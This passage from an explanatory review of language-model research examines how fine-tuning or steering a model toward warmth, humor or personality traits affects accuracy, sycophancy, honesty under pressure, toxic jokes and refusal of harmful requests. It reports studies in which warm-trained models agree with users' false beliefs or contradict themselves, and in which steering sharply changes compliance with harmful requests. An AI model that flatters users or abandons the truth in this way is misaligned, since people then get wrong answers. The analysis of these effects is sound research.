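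Cold training is an imperfect control, though. A concise, direct style may itself help on questions with a short correct answer, which would make the gap between warm and cold models larger than the effect of warmth. The researchers also had to use a lower learning-rate multiplier for the cold GPT-4o than for the warm one (0.1 instead of 0.25) because cold training was unstable, so the cold model may have changed less.

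#### The same conversations without a change of tone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added a neutral comparison: a "no-tone" model, trained on the same conversations with ChatGPT's original responses. The total change then splits into two parts:

warm − original = (no-tone − original) + (warm − no-tone)

The first part is the effect of training on these conversations at all, and the second is the leakage from warmth. Shi and colleagues rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model based on Qwen3-8B. Averaged over the three, accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

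| Test | No-tone − original | Warm − no-tone | Warm − original |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | +0.3 | −6.7 |
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | +1.3 | −5.7 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −0.3 | −5.3 |

The total loss is similar to what Ibrahim and colleagues found, but nearly all of it also occurred without warm rewriting. Individual models varied more. On TriviaQA, the warm version scored 4 points below the no-tone version for Llama and Qwen3, and 9 points above it for DeepSeek. Shi and colleagues attribute the overall loss to a mismatch between the training data, which are long chats, and the tests, which are mostly single factual questions.

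Both results could be right, because the studies tested different things. The cold-training control used only models of 32 billion parameters or more, and Llama 3.1 8B was the one warm model that had lost general knowledge. Almost any fine-tuning of this kind may harm small models. Shi and colleagues also scored TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple choice, the format in which the earlier warm models had mostly kept their scores. Their sycophancy test could hardly have detected an increase, since Llama chose the answer the user favored 96% of the time even before training. Neither study tested a no-tone version of a larger model on free-text answers, a test that would settle much of the disagreement.

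#### Warm answers to questions like those in the tests

Another experiment by Shi and colleagues does suggest that warmth can make a model less honest. They had GPT-4o answer each of 4,803 prompts on the tests' subjects twice, once in a warm tone and once in a tone that depended on the prompt's source: direct for math and logic, firm for users who were wrong, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

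The three models trained on the always-warm answers lost at most 3 points on TriviaQA and 2 on TruthfulQA and MedQA. But on MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true, they lost 23, 9 and 13 points. The models trained on varied tones scored 7 to 29 points higher than the always-warm ones. The varied answers included examples of firm correction, so the difference may reflect practice in disagreeing as much as the absence of warmth. MASK also has only 125 questions.

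The losses on the other tests may also be small partly because some of the training prompts came from the training sets of GSM8K and MedQA, which gave the models practice on very similar questions. The training also had less effect on its target. Empathy ratings on counseling questions changed by +0.14, −0.39 and +0.09 on a five-point scale, compared with +0.81, +0.05 and +0.94 for warm training on ShareGPT. Other empathy scorers mostly showed a gain.

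### Asking for warmth in a prompt

Ibrahim and colleagues also put their warmth instructions in the system prompts of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o. Prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, so damage from fine-tuning can't explain the resulting losses in accuracy. These losses were generally smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning, but they reached 12 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen when users stated false beliefs.

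Shi and colleagues tried the same prompt on two smaller models and compared it with one that forbade emotional language:

| Test | GPT-4o-mini, plain prompt | GPT-4o-mini, warm prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, plain prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, warm prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 91.5% | 84.6% | 39.0% | 64.6% |
| TriviaQA | 73.2% | 62.0% | 66.4% | 69.2% |
| MedQA | 75.6% | 73.2% | 55.0% | 42.6% |
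| Medical-o1 (medical reasoning) | 60.9% | 63.3% | 43.4% | 21.7% |

The results depend heavily on the model and the task. Shi and colleagues suspect that Llama did better at math because the long, detailed prompt helped it organize its reasoning. A neutral prompt of the same length would have tested this. TriviaQA required an exact match with the reference answer, so GPT-4o-mini's lower score there may be partly due to chattier wording.

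They also tried a more selective prompt, asking for warmth on emotional topics and directness on factual ones. GPT-4o-mini then kept nearly all of its accuracy on GSM8K (90.4%) and did slightly better on TriviaQA (74.6%). However, its empathy score on counseling questions was 3.35, down from 3.67 with the plain prompt. The instruction not to add unnecessary warmth seems to have also reduced warmth where it was needed.

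*FIGS* (2026) found a similar problem in eight models, including Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3. The benchmark has 390 conversations designed to elicit sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserves some validation. A factual system prompt reduced sycophancy in every model, but across all 500 conversations it significantly increased failures to give deserved validation in seven of them. About half of the new failures were severe.

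### Explanations for the loss of accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why warmth might lead to errors. People who want to seem kind often soften hard truths or tell white lies, so a model may have learned from human text that warmth and accommodation go together. Alternatively, raters in earlier preference training may have rewarded agreeable answers over correct ones, and warmth training may strengthen that tendency. Shi and colleagues offer an explanation that does not involve warmth, which is that fine-tuning on mismatched data causes general damage.

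The no-tone comparison and the prompt experiments can distinguish general damage from the other two explanations. In models of about 8 billion parameters, general damage seems to cause most of the loss on factual questions. In larger models, the cold-training and prompt results suggest that warmth contributes, but how much is uncertain.

It is harder to tell whether the association comes from human text or from preference training, because every model in these experiments had already been trained to be an assistant. A researcher could start with a base model, which has learned only from text, and train one copy to be warm and another with no target tone. If the warm copy were less accurate than the other, associations in text would be enough to explain the difference. It might also help to check whether warmth training shifts a model's activations along a persona vector (a steering vector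 for a personality trait) for sycophancy.

If the models had only learned to agree, their extra errors should have appeared mainly when users stated a false belief, but most of the gap remained when users stated none. The gap was larger for sad users, which fits the idea that people avoid contradicting someone who is upset, but could equally come from raters who preferred gentle answers in those situations.

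The effect of sadness also needs replication. Shi and colleagues placed sad, angry, happy or desperate statements before or after factual questions. On TriviaQA, these statements lowered scores by similar amounts, 5 points for the always-warm Llama and 4 points for the original. They even made both models less sycophantic. However, the always-warm model came from the experiment with test-like prompts, in which training had raised its empathy rating only slightly.

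The same researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, with a reward based mainly on empathy. Its empathy rating rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its scores on TriviaQA and MASK each fell by about 6 points. Its math and TruthfulQA scores did not change. The drops look like leakage from warmth, but this was a single run without a neutral control, so we can't tell which of the three explanations is right.

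### Humor

Evidence on humor is thinner and mostly concerns offensive content. Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement Undermines Safety*, gave six open models the openings of 10,000 Reddit jokes and asked for funny punchlines. In a second condition, they also told the models to imitate one of 50 famous comedians. Two kinds of detector measured the share of jokes with stereotypes or toxic content:

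| Content | Detector | Ordinary request | Comedian persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | Trained classifier | 54.9% | 59.1% |
| Stereotypes | Language model | 57.8% | 58.7% |
| Toxicity | Trained classifier | 70.9% | 75.8% |
| Toxicity | Language model | 34.6% | 39.3% |

The persona raised all four averages by 1 to 5 points. The averages themselves are much less reliable than these increases, since the classifier measured twice as much toxicity as the language model did. The averages would probably also be lower for other jokes, because Dogra and colleagues chose neutral openings of jokes whose original punchlines relied on stereotypes. The table shows the effect of imitating a comedian but not of being funny, because both conditions asked for humor.

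The correlation between the scores is a better guide to leakage from humor. When a language model rated the jokes, funniness correlated at 0.10 with stereotypes and 0.21 with toxicity. If the same correlations held among different punchlines for one opening, the covariance law would predict a small rise in toxicity as training made the jokes funnier. Part of the correlation may come from the raters. A second humor scorer, which Dogra and colleagues trained on Reddit upvotes, also tended to give higher scores to stereotypical and toxic jokes, and may have learned this from Reddit's readers.

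Asking for inoffensive jokes reduced stereotypes but had little effect on toxicity. In OLMo-2 13B, the share of stereotypical jokes fell from 61% to 52% and the share of toxic jokes from 48% to 46%. In Ministral 8B, the stereotypical share fell from 61% to 44% and the toxic share from 27% to 26%.

Dogra and colleagues also examined satirical headlines, written by three models, that people had rated as funny or not. For all three models, stereotypes were more common in the funny headlines, but the samples were small. The reported percentages correspond to 8 of 39 funny headlines and 5 of 55 unfunny ones for GPT-4, and to 25 of 117 and 21 of 158 for the three models together. The combined difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08). The toxicity results are not very informative, because the detector also flagged more than 80% of the serious headlines that the satire was based on.

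#### Training humor beside helpfulness and harmlessness

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained LLaMA-2-7B on humor together with other rewards, so that it would follow preference weights in the prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. They expected humor to conflict with helpfulness, because the helpfulness reward favors thorough, detailed answers and the humor reward favors levity.

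When the preference weights used in training were mostly near an even split, the model learned to trade harmlessness against helpfulness, but users could barely adjust the balance between humor and helpfulness. Training on more extreme weights restored that control. Lee and colleagues got even better results by adjusting the weights during training toward those on which the model performed worst.

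The results of humor training depend on what the humor reward measures. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) describes its humor reward model as a detector trained on a dataset of jokes, with an F1 score of 0.95 (a combined measure of missed jokes and false alarms). Lee and colleagues cite the same detector, and *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (2024) used it to train for humor and harmlessness together. A model can score well on this reward by writing text that resembles a joke, even if it isn't funny or doesn't suit the question.

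All three papers mainly compare training methods by their trade-offs between rewards. Neither they nor Dogra and colleagues measure whether a model gets more facts wrong as it becomes funnier, so there is no figure for humor to compare with the 7 points for warmth.

### Personality traits and task performance

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, changed a model's personality by steering individual neurons instead of using a prompt. They found neurons that were more active on text showing a high or low level of one of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). While the model ran, they amplified the neurons for one level of a trait and suppressed those for the opposite level. This produced ten personas, one high and one low for each trait.

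The experiments covered four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and six benchmarks. On the instruction-following test IFEval, all ten personas raised the average score, by 10.9 to 15.1 points. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, all ten lowered it. Low extraversion lowered it most, by 39.5 points. Results on GPQA, which tests expert knowledge, and MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning, varied more between models.

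Opposite personas shifted IFEval and BBH scores in the same direction, so part of the effect probably comes from disturbing the neurons rather than from any particular trait. Chen and colleagues don't report a control with randomly chosen neurons, which would help test this explanation.

The difference between the high and low versions of a trait is better evidence for an effect of personality. Its average size was 12.0 points for openness, 11.7 for extraversion, 8.1 for agreeableness, 6.3 for conscientiousness and 4.0 for neuroticism. On average, the high version did better for every trait except neuroticism. This comparison is still imperfect because steering toward "low" may disturb a model more than steering toward "high".

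Chen and colleagues also report that 14 of 19 comparisons matched what psychologists would predict for people. If each comparison were a coin flip, at least 14 would match about 3% of the time. The details are hard to check because the paper reports that high openness did better on 7 of 8 benchmarks, but the study used six.

Larger models may be less sensitive. Among Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the effects on BBH and GSM8K were largest at 7 billion and close to noise at 14 billion, while the effect on instruction following remained strong.

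Since different personas helped on different tasks, Chen and colleagues tried choosing personas for each question. Their method finds the most similar earlier question and recommends every persona that solved it. On MuSR, this scored 78.7% with Llama 3 8B, against 54.1% for the best fixed setting. But the method got credit if any recommended persona could solve the new question, while a real system would have to pick one. On MuSR, BBH and GSM8K, the best fixed setting scored the same as Llama without steering, so no single persona improved on the ordinary model.

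## Overlapping directions in activation steering

Adding a steering vector to the activations is a more common way to change a model's behavior than amplifying individual neurons. If the vectors for two attributes point in similar directions, adding one also adds some of the other. Several methods therefore try to reduce leakage by making the vectors perpendicular, but this has helped less than one would expect from the geometry.

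### Computing and adding a vector

The contrasting examples behind a steering vector can come from the model itself. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, computed ten vectors this way, one for each end of the Big Five personality traits. For each vector, a language model wrote five pairs of opposing system prompts and 40 questions. One pair, for example, asked for conventional solutions or for unconventional ones. Qwen2.5-7B answered half of the questions under both kinds of prompt while the researchers recorded its activations. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

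v = (average activation when showing the trait) − (average activation when suppressing it)

They then added α times the vector to the activations at one layer. On a scale of 0 to 100, the "outgoing" vector raised the score for outgoing behavior from 45.4 to 85.0 with α = 1 and to 97.7 with α = 2. Across all ten vectors, the average score rose from about 49 without steering to 71 with steering at layer 20, but only to between 50 and 57 at the other four layers they tried.

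### What the cosine predicts

The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their overlap:

cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) = (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖)

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and in a space that large, two random directions are almost perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is usually within 0.03 of zero.

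Suppose the rest of the model determines attribute j from how far the activation lies along vⱼ. Adding αvᵢ moves the activation in that direction by

α ‖vᵢ‖ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

If vᵢ has length 1 and its cosine with vⱼ is 0.46, each unit of steering toward attribute i also steers the model 0.46 units toward attribute j. If the cosine is negative, steering toward i lowers attribute j.

Overlaps of this size are common. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) compared vectors for five conversational tones in Llama 3.2 3B. At one middle layer, the cosine was 0.46 between casual and empathetic and −0.45 between concise and expert. The negative value fits the earlier finding that prompts for concise answers make the answers seem less expert, although that finding came from other models. Among Feng and colleagues' personality vectors, the cosine was 0.75 between calm and dependable, 0.64 between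 outgoing and careless, and −0.71 between calm and careless. They attribute these overlaps to associations and stereotypes in the model's training text.

The cosine predicts the direction of leakage better than its size. The vectors for nervous and careless have a cosine of 0.60. When Feng and colleagues added the "nervous" vector with a coefficient of 2, nervousness rose from 13.0 to 96.8 and carelessness from 2.8 to 18.2. Carelessness therefore rose only 18% as much as nervousness. A cosine of 0.60 does not imply 60% leakage, because vectors differ in length and behavior doesn't change in proportion to the activations.

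### Why perpendicular vectors can still leak

The overlap between two vectors is easy to remove by subtracting from vᵢ its component along vⱼ. The result is perpendicular to vⱼ and, at a cosine of 0.46, keeps 89% of vᵢ's length. Steering with it would prevent leakage into attribute j if that attribute depended only on movement along vⱼ.

However, vⱼ describes how activations differ between two sets of examples, which is not the same as how the model responds when someone changes an activation. Let gⱼ be the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation raises attribute j's score fastest. For a small step,

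change in attribute j ≈ α (gⱼ · vᵢ)

Leakage therefore depends on the overlap between vᵢ and gⱼ. In two dimensions, let vᵢ = (1, 0), vⱼ = (0, 1) and gⱼ = (0.4, 1). The two steering vectors are perpendicular, but each unit of steering along vᵢ still raises attribute j by 0.4.

Making vᵢ perpendicular to gⱼ would not fully prevent leakage either, because the later layers are nonlinear and gⱼ changes with the activation. Suppose, for example, that attribute j's score is the product xy of the activation's two components. Adding 1 to x raises the score by y, so the score doesn't change where y is 0 but rises by 3 where y is 3. The same vector can therefore leak on some prompts and not on others.

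The examples themselves are another source of leakage, because a difference of averages captures every difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. The definition of "outgoing" in *PERSONA* includes being talkative, so the outgoing responses are probably longer, and the vector may partly represent length. Making the vector perpendicular to the other nine personality vectors would not reliably remove the length component, because none of them was built to represent length.

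Siu and colleagues hypothesize a more general cause, superposition. A model may represent more features than its activations have dimensions, in which case the features cannot all be perpendicular and any steering vector will affect several at once. Confirming this would require identifying the features responsible for a particular side effect and showing that the steering vector affects them.

### Steering against hallucination and bias

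SteeringSafety, a benchmark by Siu and colleagues, shows that side effects are hard to predict from the name of the target attribute. They tested five methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Three add a direction to the activations, and the other two remove the activation's component along a direction or reset it to a typical value.

In one set of experiments, they steered the models away from intrinsic hallucination, which means contradicting or going beyond a text supplied in the prompt. This reduced hallucination in both Gemma and Llama, but it also made Gemma agree more often with left-leaning opinions and Llama with right-leaning ones. Across the models, the political shifts ranged from 28% to the left to 25% to the right. They were especially large when the researchers stopped filtering out settings that disturb ordinary responses.

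Siu and colleagues do not claim to know why this happened. Some of the examples contain a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training, and the correct response is to follow the passage. A vector from such examples might therefore represent deference to the prompt as well as accuracy, which could affect whether a model agrees with an opinion in the prompt. But this would not explain why the two models moved in opposite directions.

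Steering against bias closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect bias score, but it still changed hallucination rates in Gemma and Qwen. In some settings, steering made Qwen rely less on stereotypes in multiple-choice questions but agree more often with toxic statements about demographic groups, another kind of bias.

Side effects also depend on how researchers find and apply the direction. On Llama, steering along the difference between average activations reduced extrinsic hallucination (unsupported claims) about as much as steering along the direction in which the examples' activations varied most. However, the first method increased intrinsic hallucination, while the second reduced it. In a separate part of the benchmark, steering that suppressed refusals changed nearly every other safety measure and consistently worsened social behaviors such as sycophancy.

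Reasoning scores barely changed in any of these experiments, with an average drift below 2%, so a developer who checked only for lost ability would have missed most of the side effects.

Conditional steering, which intervenes only when a prompt's activations are similar enough to a reference, helped somewhat. It usually had at least as much effect on the target as unfiltered steering and less effect on everything else. It worked poorly for bias because the bias questions were too similar to ordinary prompts, so the system intervened too often. It also didn't prevent side effects in Llama, where steering against intrinsic hallucination still made the model more biased, less accurate on moral questions and more likely to answer harmful requests.

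### Comparison with prompting

SteeringSafety compares activation methods with one another, and the SteerScope suite also compares them with ordinary prompts. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Nineteen change activations, two use prompts and two fine-tune the model. For each of 500 target concepts, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 72 pairs of responses, one with the concept and one without. GPT-4o-mini scored steered responses from 0 to 2 on how clearly they expressed the concept.

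On both models, every activation method that expressed the concepts more strongly than the better prompting method also had larger side effects on average. For example, A-PSR, which learns how strongly to steer at each token, raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, but its other scores worsened by an average of 11% and 12% of their range. Methods that train the intervention on examples generally did better than those that compute a direction from averages. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because training gives feedback on the resulting text.

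The side effects were often larger with non-English prompts. The table shows results for the smaller model, first with English prompts and then averaged over Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. All scores are on two-point scales.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance to the prompt | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96, 1.03 | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31, 1.34 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.07, 0.05 |
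| HyperSteer (a network that generates the vectors) | 0.79, 0.80 | 0.34, 0.72 | 0.16, 0.45 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.27, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.58 |

The target effect hardly changed between languages, but the losses of relevance and fluency more than doubled for HyperSteer and the difference-of-averages method. A vector can therefore look more selective in a test on familiar prompts than it will be in use.

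Some of the lost relevance may be unavoidable. The concepts came from a catalog of features inside Gemma and the prompts were general instructions, so a response has to stray from the instruction to express an unrelated concept. But prompting had the same difficulty and lost much less relevance.

Yang and colleagues found that very weak steering sometimes improved scores it was not meant to affect. When they reversed the vector, these gains disappeared or became losses. This suggests that the vectors are specifically associated with other attributes, because a general disturbance should affect scores similarly in both directions.

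Activation steering may still suit some purposes despite this comparison. Some activation methods did better than prompting on individual measures, and the overall ranking uses a composite score in which gains on one measure can cancel losses on another. Activation steering can also produce stronger target effects than prompting, and an operator can adjust its strength continuously. Both models in the comparison date from 2024 and belong to the same family, so the result may not hold for other models.

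### Steering during fine-tuning

Developers can also use steering vectors to limit how much of an unwanted trait a model learns from its training data. In preventative steering, they add the vector for the trait while they fine-tune the model on data that shows it. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the model's parameters need to change less to fit the data. They then remove the vector, which should leave the model with less of the trait than ordinary fine-tuning would.

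Earlier work recommended this method because it preserved scores on MMLU, the test of broad knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked whether it also preserved refusals. They fine-tuned three models on data that shows hallucination, with steering strengths from 0 to 3, and then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark:

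| Model | Harmful requests answered, no steering | Harmful requests answered, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector was meant to reduce hallucination, but it changed refusals much more. Most of the change in refusals happened at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96% for every model. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the strength increased, and the text remained coherent.

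A difference in percentage points somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the hallucination scores started close to their maximum and the underlying tendency could have weakened considerably before the score fell. The fine-tuning data also affected refusals. Without steering, the models trained on hallucination data answered 61% to 91% of the harmful requests, compared with 8% to 48% for the same models trained on sycophantic data. Tang and colleagues think steering may have produced much of the apparent improvement by keeping the hallucination data from reducing refusals.

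HarmBench and XSTest, another set of unsafe prompts, sometimes gave different results. Compliance on XSTest leveled off at roughly 25% to 30% for the smaller Qwen model and 37% to 43% for the larger one, even as their HarmBench rates approached zero. For sycophancy, the changes were smaller and sometimes went in opposite directions. In Llama, compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench but fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on XSTest. In the larger Qwen model, compliance started and ended at 48% on HarmBench but rose from 42% to 59% on XSTest.

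Each result comes from a single training run, and Tang and colleagues report no confidence intervals. The small sycophancy shifts could easily be noise. The drops of 39 to 85 points on HarmBench are less likely to be noise because they occurred in all three models. For the largest model, the researchers chose the layers by scaling up the settings from the smaller Qwen model, so other layers might give different results.

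### Do personality traits interfere?

Experiments on the Big Five traits have produced conflicting estimates of leakage. Feng and colleagues found small effects when they held the "outgoing" vector at a strength of 1 and varied the "compassionate" vector from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1.

They also found that the side effects of combined vectors can be additive. The "inventive" vector raised carelessness by 0.7 points, the "nervous" vector raised it by 7.7, and the two together raised it by 8.4, exactly the sum. If this were true in general, developers could predict the leakage from a combination of vectors by testing each one separately.

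Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, found much larger effects in Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. They computed one vector per trait from text labeled as high or low on that trait, and steered the models in both directions. GPT-4o-mini scored the responses on all five traits from 1 to 5. The researchers then repeated the experiment with several methods of reducing the overlap between vectors. The strictest method adjusts all five vectors together until every cosine is practically zero. The table shows the difference between steering up and steering down in Llama with these perpendicular vectors:

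| Steered trait | Agreeableness | Extraversion | Openness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | **3.67** | 2.44 | 2.89 | 2.78 | −3.11 |
| Extraversion | 1.25 | **3.00** | 1.88 | −0.38 | −2.50 |
| Openness | 2.70 | 3.00 | **2.90** | 1.90 | −3.00 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.56 | −1.11 | 1.44 | **2.89** | −2.00 |
| Neuroticism | −3.13 | −1.63 | −1.38 | −2.50 | **3.25** |

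The openness vector changed extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than it changed openness. On average, the target traits moved by 3.1 points and the others by 2.2. With a milder correction that left cosines of up to 0.53, the averages were 3.0 and 2.3. Removing the remaining overlap therefore barely reduced leakage.

Removing the overlap may also have reduced the quality of the text. When Llama was steered on openness in Bhandari and colleagues' earlier work, fluency scores were 5.0 for the high setting and 3.8 for the low one. With most of the corrected vectors, they were about 4.4 and 2.8. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the overlap contained something the model needs for fluent writing. It is less clear whether removing the overlap weakens steering. Steering strength stayed about the same in the new experiments, but *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), the group's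 earlier paper, reports that strict orthogonality weakened it substantially.

One correction made each vector perpendicular to those before it, so the result depended on their order, and it reversed some of the vectors. With the corrected vectors, steering Llama toward conscientiousness lowered conscientiousness by 3.00 points, and steering toward extraversion lowered extraversion by 3.13. At least one corrected vector was the exact opposite of the original, which suggests that the numerical procedure flipped its sign. The reversals therefore probably reveal little about the traits.

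#### Why the results differ

Both studies measured how steering toward agreeableness affects extraversion, so their results for that pair can be compared:

| | Feng and colleagues | Bhandari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
| Examples behind the vectors | The model's own answers under opposing prompts | Text labeled high or low on each trait |
| Trait pairs tested | A few | All 20 |
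| Change in agreeableness | 13.1 points out of 100 | 3.67 points on a 1–5 scale |
| Change in extraversion | 1.9 points out of 100 | 2.44 points on a 1–5 scale |
| Side effect divided by target effect | 0.15 | 0.66 |

Feng and colleagues' test could detect little leakage because extraversion and agreeableness were already high before they added the "compassionate" vector. The "outgoing" vector had raised extraversion from 45 to about 85, and agreeableness was at 91. A better test would leave extraversion at its unsteered level. The pair with the largest reported cosine, calm and dependable, has the same problem because the unsteered model already scores 96 and 94 on those traits.

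Bhandari and colleagues' results may overstate leakage. They moved most traits across much of the scale, and side effects generally grow with steering strength. In their scores, most of the desirable traits also rise together while neuroticism falls. They interpret this as movement along a broad social dimension inside the model, but a halo effect in the judge could produce the same pattern, and the study had no human raters to check for one. Feng and colleagues compared their judge with three human experts and found an average correlation of 0.91, but only for the trait each vector was meant to change.

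The Ministral results are harder to attribute to a halo effect alone. Steering that model toward neuroticism with perpendicular vectors changed its neuroticism score by only −0.13 but lowered its extraversion score by 1.13 and its conscientiousness score by 0.88.

Feng and colleagues' safety test also shows leakage outside the five traits. Unsteered Qwen2.5 7B complied with 25.3% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench test. Compliance rose to 29.8% with the "inventive" vector and fell to 20.5% with the "consistent" vector, which represents the opposite end of the same trait. The changes are modest, but their opposite signs suggest that they depend on the direction of steering and don't result only from disturbing the model.

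The experiments show that steering one trait can change another even when their vectors are perpendicular, but they do not establish how large the leakage is at ordinary steering strengths. Measuring that would require testing all the pairs at matched strengths on the same models, starting from ordinary trait levels and using human ratings of the unsteered traits.

### Methods for steering several attributes

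Newer methods go beyond adding fixed vectors. Most are designed to keep several requested attributes from interfering with each other. Their tests measure whether those attributes improve together, which does not show whether an attribute the user did not mention stays the same.

#### Separate subspaces

A subspace is a set of directions that a method can use in any combination. *MSRS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each attribute a small subspace of its own and adds a shared one for directions that several attributes have in common. It first averages the model's activations on each attribute's examples and finds the main directions that these averages share. It then removes the shared part and looks for each attribute's own directions in what remains. The method also trains a small network to set how much each direction is used for a given activation, with a penalty for using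 directions that belong to other attributes.

To test whether the separation helps, they compared it with training all attributes in one common space:

| Model | Training | Truthfulness | Avoiding bias | Following instructions | Refusing harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Common space | 29.6 | 63.7 | 30.0 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Separate and shared | 32.5 | 62.7 | 36.0 | 52.9 |
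| Qwen2 7B | Common space | 29.8 | 63.7 | 43.4 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | Separate and shared | 34.7 | 64.2 | 45.1 | 44.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Common space | 30.3 | 61.5 | 33.0 | 66.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Separate and shared | 30.1 | 64.4 | 38.0 | 69.3 |

All scores are out of 100, and higher is better. Ten of the twelve scores improved, and the other two fell by no more than a point. Separate subspaces therefore seem to reduce conflicts between requested attributes, although several of the gains are small.

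Jiang and colleagues also tried steering each attribute at the token most relevant to it, instead of always at the last token of the prompt. The trade-off remained on Llama 3, where this change raised another measure of truthfulness from 52.7 to 56.3 but lowered instruction following from 36 to 32 and refusal from 52.9 to 51.1.

#### Token-level gating

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, let the strength of each vector vary from token to token. Their method, MAT-Steer, changes an activation a to

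a + G₁(a)θ₁ + G₂(a)θ₂ + … + G_T(a)θ_T

Here θ₁ to θ_T are the steering vectors for T attributes. Each gate G is a number between 0 and 1 that the method calculates from the activation. In the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the gate for bias should be high at "harmed" and close to zero at "the". Training penalizes gates that open on text that is already acceptable, gates that open too often, and vectors that overlap. The method also rescales each changed activation to its original length.

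On Llama 3.1 8B, MAT-Steer raised accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on truthfulness questions, from 48.1% to 57.6% on toxicity and from 51.8% to 60.3% on bias. It did better on all three than the fine-tuning methods and other steering methods in the study. The gates also seem to work as intended. On toxic sentences, the average gate was 0.61 for toxicity and 0.14 for the other attributes, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 on neutral sentences.

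Nguyen and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time and remeasured truthfulness. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points without the penalty for overlapping vectors, by 3.9 without the penalty for opening the gates too often, and by 4.6 without the penalty for changing acceptable text. Deciding when to steer therefore mattered more than keeping the vectors perpendicular, which is consistent with the weak effect of orthogonality in the personality experiments.

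The results on open-ended responses are less informative about leakage. MAT-Steer beat the strongest competing steering method in 55.8% of comparisons on HelpSteer prompts, but a win meant a higher average score across all five HelpSteer attributes. Since verbosity and complexity are two of the five, a response could win partly by being longer and more complex.

#### Nonlinear classifiers and rotation

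K-Steering replaces fixed vectors with a classifier. Ghasemi and colleagues describe this kind of method as training a classifier to recognize attributes from activations, then using its gradient to guide the steering. A nonlinear classifier has a different gradient for each activation, so the steering direction can adapt to the text, unlike a fixed vector. However, the gradient raises the classifier's score for an attribute, which may not change the response as intended. The classifier also needs retraining whenever someone adds or replaces an attribute.

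Ghasemi and colleagues' method, ORBIT, rotates activations and needs no training. It combines the directions for all requested attributes into one subspace and splits each activation into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it. It rotates the inside part toward the requested attributes without changing its length, and leaves the outside part unchanged. If an activation already points toward an attribute, ORBIT does not steer it further toward that attribute.

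For example, suppose two requested attributes have perpendicular directions, and the part of an activation in the plane they span is (−3, −4), which opposes both. The method weights each attribute in proportion to how strongly the activation opposes it, which gives a target direction of (0.6, 0.8). It then rotates that part of the activation to (3, 4), keeping its length at 5. Adding two long vectors instead could make the activation much larger, which may disrupt later layers.

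Ghasemi and colleagues tested combinations of up to three attributes on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five conversational tones and five personality traits. Their main score is positive only if every requested attribute improves, so a method cannot succeed by letting one attribute dominate. ORBIT did better than both K-Steering and simple addition on all three models while keeping responses coherent. Leaving part of an activation unchanged does not fully protect unrequested attributes, because later layers combine it with the part that was changed.

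*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trains the steering vector for each new personality trait on activations that the earlier vectors have already changed. The resulting vectors are close to perpendicular, which the paper presents as evidence that users can control the traits independently. Bhandari and colleagues' vectors were also perpendicular and still changed other traits, so independent control has to be tested on the model's responses.

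## Separating attributes in the reward model

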